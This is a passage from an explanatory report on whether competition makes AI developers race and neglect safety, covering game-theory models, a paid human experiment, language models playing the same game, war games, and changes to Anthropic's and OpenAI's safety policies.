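| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

The lower boundary is the point at which pacing becomes worth as much as a joint race. Below it, pacing is worth less and cannot last, because each firm can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever the other does. A firm that races alone pushes the frontier exactly as far as two racing firms would, so it faces the same danger, and it earns at least as much because its rival is no further ahead.

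Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes the upper boundary. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth if it slows to speed *g*. If both firms slowed, each would recover (1 − *g*)*β*, because its rival's progress would cut less into its profits. Slowing alone therefore becomes worthwhile only at a higher hazard than slowing together. Above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival doesn't, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. This argument requires a firm that is ahead, because a firm level with a racing rival can't hold back the frontier.

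The middle range is wider the more each firm's progress hurts the other. If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, it runs from 0.05 to 0.10, and a hazard of 0.08 falls inside it. Suppose for a moment that the firms had to fix their speeds for good at the start. The formulas then give these values:

| This firm | Its rival | Value to this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Paces | 12.5 |
| Paces | Paces | 10 |
| Races | Races | 7.7 |
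| Paces | Races | 4.3 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race if they had to fix their speeds in advance. Pacing is possible because they can adjust their speeds as they go. A firm would get 12.5 only if its rival kept pacing while falling further behind. A rival that sees the firm pull away can speed up at once, which leaves the firm with a negligible lead in a joint race worth 7.7.

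Fudenberg and Koh also consider plans that depend on past behavior, such as both firms pacing until one races, then both racing forever. The threat is credible in the middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever. With this threat, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing.

But at the same hazard rate, each firm may race because it expects the other to race. A firm can't escape this outcome just by pacing first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the leader paces until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, pacing until then is the leader's best choice.

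In the middle range, the claim that "our rivals will not slow down" can therefore be correct but incomplete, because both firms might have slowed down if each had expected the other to.

Unlike in Tan's model, the size of the danger matters here, because both firms can stay on the safety line. The more dangerous it is to cross, the more they gain by staying there.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress on safety favours pacing, since a firm that paces then gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, so a hazard of 0.08 becomes high enough to rule out racing. But when Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise in proportion to the distance past the line, racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could.

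Patience also favors restraint when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. When the hazard is constant, patience does not change the boundaries.

Whether firms prefer to pause also depends on where they start. Systems that are already past the line remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up is itself risky. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, firms that are level and past the line prefer pausing together to racing on only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. Two firms that would accept a slowdown early on may therefore reject one later.

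In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety line moves regardless of what the firms do, and both firms know where it is. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, and they can disagree about how dangerous their current systems are. A firm that thinks it is below the line sees no reason to slow down, even if its rival thinks they both crossed it long ago.

### When only the leader wants to stop

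One side may also prefer to pause while the other prefers to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this possibility as a game between two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Two coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A third, Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

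Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and let the harm from losing control exceed it. On this scale, unlike Armstrong and colleagues', extinction can be much worse than coming second, even for bitter enemies. Roussel and colleagues also assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", depending mainly on how far ahead the leading state is and how harmful a loss of control would be. If the harm would be great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be small, both race, most likely when they are nearly level. In between, the result can be a stag hunt, in which both would pause if each trusted the other. It can also be what they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the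 leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

In subversion, the laggard races while the leader pauses, which is a problem for the hope that a cautious leader will set an example. The follower also races while the leader waits in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but it joins the leader in showing restraint once it has caught up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once between racing and pausing, so the laggard has no later chance to stop.

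When the winner's advantage is smaller, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as harmful for a mutual pause to be possible. Some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence may also encourage a pause, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed.

The states in the model act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint. Their evidence includes warnings from leading researchers and polls of the American public. This shows concern among scientists and voters, but the model is about states, and a government that shares the concern may still fear losing more.

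### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between racing and restraint. Three AI companies, or labs, go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps it constant throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

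In Gan's model of three labs, the risk of catastrophe rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as labs learn more about safety, which takes time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. Gan compares the research shares that labs choose separately with the single share for every lab that would maximise their combined payoff.

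| Case | Research share of computing power | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan explains the difference by asking when a lab would accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, all three labs arrive a month later, so their odds of winning don't change. The only loss comes from receiving the payoff later, and Gan sets that loss at 0.25% a month. Another month is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

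A lab that decides alone needs a much larger reduction in the hazard, about 8.3 points, before it accepts the extra month. It ignores the benefit that its caution brings to the other two labs, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. It also falls behind in the race for the prize, which adds another 7.5.

How much of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on what is removed first, because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the gain in the contest, were three times as large. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard from its own research, the probability drops from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's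 average share over the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average falls to 44%, so the ignored hazard accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

### What Gan assumes and what the model adds

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Gan has no measurement of how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and chooses the value at which three self-interested labs would put exactly half their computing power into research. With that value, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

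The model therefore can't test whether labs race. Gan assumes that they do, works out how strong the contest must be to make them race, and calculates what would happen without it. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would put 8% of their computing power into research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would put every spare chip into research. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require measuring the value of a head start independently of the labs' speed, such as by how many customers a company keeps after a rival overtakes it.

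The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. No value for the head start then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. Impatience and the ignored hazard would be enough to make labs go faster than the assumed speed, even if speed didn't improve their chances of winning the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

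The 69 months also deserve some caution. By Gan's formula, a single lab with no rivals would choose the same 0.06% of computing power as the common rule, but it is hard to imagine a profitable company nearly ending its research because it had no competitors. In the model, labs earn nothing from better products along the way, so delay lowers a lab's payoff only through the low discount rate. Computing power also doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so even a tiny share is enough to finish the work. The row with a 12-month limit on delay is closer to something a government might try, and the chance of catastrophe in that row is 47%.

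### One lab's restraint and a voluntary accord

When one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set for all three labs, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. With three labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment, but in Gan's model they may slow down or speed up.

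Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can sustain pacing by themselves. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond if another lab breaks the pledge, and Gan acknowledges that allowing strategies to change over time could alter the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep their promise because they expect a prompt response if they break it. Whether a pledge among real companies held would depend on how quickly they could detect and respond to a breach.

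Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab has as much reason to hurry as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1%. The model cannot predict whether the accord's audits would raise the safety share that much, or how well they would work.

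### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Gan finds that open publication would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs together, so each would bear the full hazard its own work creates. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real publication comes late and leaves things out. The model also omits foreign rivals, who would get the findings too, so a country that published everything might slow the race at home while helping a competitor abroad catch up.

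Developers can also let rivals see how advanced their systems are without revealing how they built them. Whether this helps depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams are safest when they know least, but in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, hidden capabilities make it harder to pace development.

To show why, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm keeps new systems internal for a fixed time before deploying them, and that its rival can't see them until then. During that time, a firm could race in secret and build a lead that its rival could not erase. With the earlier numbers (*α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15), their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about two years when the hazard is 6% a year, and up to about eight years when it is 8%. At 10% or more, pacing can survive any delay, and below 5% it fails even with a very short one.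 Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment. An outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier AI systems, could track that progress from inside the company.

The two models give different results because their developers can do different things with what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose only once, so learning how close the contest is can tempt a leader to cut safety but can't help anyone respond to a broken agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use information to respond to broken agreements. An inspector who reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed speed would give them much of the information they need, while revealing less about how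 close the contest was, which is the information that does harm in the 2013 model.

Even information about whether a rival has stopped can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. If news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice and follow. Faster news solves that problem but can create a new one when each firm also suspects that the other might never stop. The firms could both stop immediately, but each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster the news, the less a firm loses by waiting for that proof, and if both wait, neither stops.

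An example from Fudenberg and Koh shows the effect. A very dangerous technology has a hazard rate of 1 per unit of time, taken here to be a year, and each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that if news takes two years on average to arrive, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If it takes 15 months, stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms race until disaster. If it takes six months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

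## What do experiments and war games show about racing?

Many of the mathematical models depend on how developers respond to each other, which researchers can't determine through algebra. They have therefore paid people to race against a stranger, had language models play the same game, and watched groups act out a race between companies and governments.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The game is a version of the one Han and other colleagues simulated in 2019. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. After each round, the players saw each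 other's choices, positions and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but the loser faced none.

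With the average race length of nine rounds, a player who never changes course can expect these earnings:

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

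At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, since each player does better by matching the rival's choice.

But real players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes Safe harder to sustain than the table suggests. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

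### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. One was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The other was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked beforehand, would predict how they played. The data supported neither. From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

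Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a comparison of participants' averages, but not in the regressions, which control for nationality and other characteristics. Controlling for nationality matters because 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

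After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose what to test after seeing the data. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than patterns predicted in advance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time. (This figure applies to a player in an average position whose own last choice was Safe.)

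The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead made fewer Unsafe choices (coefficient −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off, and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices (the coefficients sum to just above zero). The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

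Even the response to opponents is less certain than it looks. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout the race, the coefficient on the opponent's last choice drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057). They also caution that none of these associations isolates how one round's choice affects the next, because each choice reflects everything that has happened so far. For example, two players who have been provoking each other since the first round will look as if each is reacting to the other's latest move.

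### From the result to the advice

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, instead of focusing only on individual risk. This may be good advice, but they did not vary competitive pressure. Every participant had one rival and the same prize for finishing ahead. They list this among the study's limitations.

Nobody played without a rival either, so there is no baseline for measuring racing in the strict sense. Suppose, though, that a solo player were guaranteed the 100 points unless there was a setback. At a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice in a nine-round race would earn 1.4 extra points but lose about 7 on average, so a sensible player would choose Safe. This suggests that competition led to many of the Unsafe choices. But people might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because they liked the higher immediate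 pay or misjudged the odds, and only a group without rivals could show how often.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments that give the advice some outside support. In these experiments, people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-takes-all or when they were unlikely to win. But few of the experiments involved a repeated race in which risky choices speed a player up and add to a danger that builds over time.

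The advice also plays down individual risk on weak evidence. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, but both figures are very high. Fines or liability would more likely raise a small private risk to a moderate one. The comparison with the 10% group, though flawed, suggests that such an increase might change behaviour.

A more basic difference from the policy debate is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, so a player can do better by losing the race. For example, in a nine-round race at 90%, one player might always choose Unsafe while the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, staying half a step behind. The winner can expect about 12 points, while the loser is certain to keep 16.6.

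The disasters that Tan and Gan model ruin every developer at once, including those behind in the race. It isn't clear how people would behave if the setback were shared. They might take more care, because falling behind would not protect them, or less, because others would bear part of the damage from their choices.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment. Several of the models, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models.

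Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

Players with similar averages could still play differently. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group the records by their sequence of moves and positions, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly Safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the eleven, although its average was similar to people's.

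The models' choices also depended on different things. For people, the opponent's previous choice was by far the best predictor of their own next choice. Among the models, this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. According to the table above, those choices earn two identical players the most, though the results don't show that the model worked this out.

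Game theory did not predict the human results well either. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model's standard setting, 99% of choices are Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's Unsafe choices did not fall this sharply. To match people's behavior, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation depend only very weakly on success and add more random switching between strategies. The adjusted model fits the averages better, but it includes so much randomness that the fit is not strong evidence that people were following its strategies.

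It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 16.7% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then altered the model's choices when P meant "safe" but not when Q did, although the game was the same.

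Instructions could outweigh every other influence on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had a particular appetite for risk, on a scale of six levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make simulated developers race or hold back, which is a good reason not to treat them as stand-ins for people, let alone companies.

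### Forty-three war games

In a war game, people play governments or companies and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on such exercises for *AI 2027*. The most thorough account of a war game about an AI race is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024.

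Four teams play, two as technology companies and two as the governments of the United States and China. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep its actions or its funding choices secret. Research moves the teams through a fixed sequence of technologies that ends in "radically transformative AI", which the game treats as comparable to the industrial or agricultural revolution. A facilitator decides the results of the teams' actions, often using dice, and a final roll determines whether the most advanced system is safe.

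Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, think-tank researchers, insurance staff and, in four sessions, people from AI companies. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that community worry about AI risk.

When companies published their research, they almost always ended up racing, even though one would, if anything, expect players like these to be cautious. Company teams urged governments to take safety seriously but neglected it themselves until late in the game. Facilitators explicitly gave almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

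Some players paused before the final level of technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to better outcomes, though they suspect such pauses are less realistic. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few sessions, and usually at least one important party then tried to cheat.

Players also did things that most of the formal models leave out. They stole each other's research in every session, and in quite a few sessions the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. This frequently happened even when the leader had worked hard on safety, because the losing state feared permanent domination. Models in which players choose only between speed and care omit this risk to a cautious leader.

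### What the rules put in

Companies raced ahead in the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had designed it so that companies would do so unless governments acted early. The researchers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players that progress might surprise them.

Some findings come more or less directly from the facilitators' rulings. One reported pattern is that China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States can. But when an American team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators made it pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. That may be realistic, but the facilitators were then observing the result of their own judgement.

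The players' expectations also shaped the results. People playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, though nobody had told them to. The facilitators found that China behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. Since most of the players came from Europe and the United States, these results are mainly evidence of how Westerners with an interest in AI imagine China.

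Facilitators sometimes secretly asked the parties to an agreement whether they wanted to break it, which may have given them the idea. Such prompting is less likely to explain why teams refused to delay deployment, because facilitators also asked whether they wanted to delay, and none chose to. The format probably still contributed to the refusal. Teams had winning conditions to meet, the session was nearly over, and losing the final roll of the dice did players no real harm. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided part of this problem by hiding which round would be the last.

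The games also produced little quantitative data. Facilitators filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most of the patterns come from a structured discussion among three people who designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have steered the story, both openly and unintentionally. Their claims that something happened "usually" or "in quite a few games" are often not based on a count.

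### How to vary the competition

Paid experiments can test whether people behave as a model assumes, for example by becoming careless when a rival does. They can't show how strongly a company would react, because a company has a board, lawyers, a reputation and far more at stake than a participant playing for £2. War games are better for finding moves that modellers forgot, such as an attack by the losing side, but how often an attack happens in a game is weak evidence of how likely it is in the world. Games between language models show how those models act under particular prompts, but a company's executives may act quite differently.

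A study of whether competition makes developers careless would have to vary only the competition. One could randomly assign people to three versions of Fernández Domingos and Han's game, with the same speeds, round payments and risks in each. In the first, they would play alone and keep the 100 points unless they had a setback. In the second, they would have a rival but split the prize equally regardless of who finished ahead, much as Tan proposes. The third would be the existing contest. The difference between the first and third versions would measure racing in the strict sense. The second would show whether people still speed up when being ahead earns them nothing extra.

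Theoretical models give different predictions about how the number of rivals affects racing. Gan predicts in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each lab races harder as more join, provided that extra labs don't by themselves add to the industry's total hazard. In Polborn's model, recklessness peaks with two rivals when the players would lose more in a catastrophe than they could gain by winning. Pham and colleagues tested races with three, four and five language models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But adding players also changed the payments in each round and the length of the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition. A better test would keep the payments fixed and compare a setback that hits only the winner with one that wipes out everybody's earnings.

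Another version could test the rival-response claim by having people knowingly play against a computer program that switches from Unsafe to Safe in a randomly chosen round. Because the timing would be random, any change in the players' behaviour afterwards would be a response to the switch. The existing regressions cannot establish that players are responding to their rivals.

War games can be compared in the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention "alternative conditions" games, in which organisers change the players' situation to see how their decisions change. Intelligence Rising could be run with one leading company in some sessions and three in others, under facilitators who did not help design it. In 2023 its organisers added a ready-made menu of policies to some sessions, but left those sessions out of their analysis. Comparing them with the rest could show whether governments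 in the game were slow because of the race or because players had to invent every policy from scratch.

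## Have AI companies behaved as the race models predict?

The conduct of real companies is a rougher test of the race models than a well-designed experiment, because nobody can observe the same AI industry with and without competition. But the companies have far more at stake than participants in an experiment playing for two pounds, and they have left a long record of promises, delays and releases, much of it from 2026.

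### What would count for and against

The prediction would gain support if a company cut its safety work soon after a rival moved ahead, or dropped a promise because its rivals had not made the same one. It would lose support if a company accepted a costly delay while its rivals carried on.

Any of these events can have another cause. A company may shorten its tests because it has found better ones, or drop a promise because it proved unworkable. It may delay a model because of an accident, fear of lawsuits, a security flaw or a product that doesn't work yet.

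A company can slow down after an accident without contradicting the race models. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would destroy a lab's own value along with everyone else's, so a lab that comes to see its research as more dangerous has a selfish reason to slow down. If a company stops training after an accident, that disproves the claim that no company will ever stop, but the company may still be racing in the strict sense.

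Close competition isn't evidence that companies have cut safety work either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has counted frequent changes in which company has the leading model. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the lead could change hands just as often among companies that each did all the safety work they would have done alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow gap gives the leader a reason to cut corners on safety, but finding a narrow gap doesn't show that the leader has done so.

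Faster progress is also poor evidence of racing, because a company could speed up by using AI in its research without doing any less safety work. WPXI reports that METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself.

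### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and to wait if those safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they grew faster than the company's safety procedures.

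Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It instead lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do and, separately, those that it thinks would manage the risks if the whole industry adopted them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

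Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

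Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND judged that the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

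None of these reasons is that a rival was catching up, and if nobody can build a safeguard, a company without competitors can't build it either. But the old policy already required a pause when a safeguard wasn't ready. The difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic expected the pledge to become a real constraint, but not why it chose to give up the pledge instead of accepting the constraint.

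For that, Anthropic needed a reason not to stop. Competition is the obvious candidate, and Semafor's account of the lead condition supports it, but there are others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons for opposing a halt to AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival, and the rivals he names are states.

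*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The insider accepts that Anthropic nevertheless gave people the impression that the commitments were binding. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong went further, writing that Anthropic employees had said so more than a dozen times.

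Anthropic had always reserved the right to do roughly what it did in February. The episode still supports a modest form of the race prediction, that a company won't keep a burdensome promise indefinitely if its competitors haven't made the same one.

The change Anthropic announced in February doesn't show that the company cut the safety work it was already doing. It had introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025, and it said in the announcement that it had been working to improve them since. The change affected the barrier to future models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

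In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, according to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's caution slows its competitors only if its commitment convinces them, and a company that is free to pause but not obliged to gives them little to rely on.

The policy also produced some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and thezvi agrees that this mattered. But Anthropic also said it had been able to meet its third level of safeguards at a reasonable cost, and companies that copy each other's affordable precautions may still refuse expensive ones.

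### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) gives the conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing such adjustments was one of the points that drew criticism.

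One argument for such a clause is that OpenAI may protect few people by withholding a dangerous ability that a rival's system already gives criminals. But the test compares OpenAI's next step with a world that the rival has already made worse. If two companies both applied it, each could treat the other's latest release as the new baseline, and safeguards could weaken a great deal through steps that each added little risk. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than its rival's limits this, because two companies can't both meet such a condition at once.

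OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standard if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's two lists separate what it will do alone from the further precautions it recommends that all developers take together. Both companies have put in writing that their precautions depend partly on what their competitors do, which is what the race models assume.

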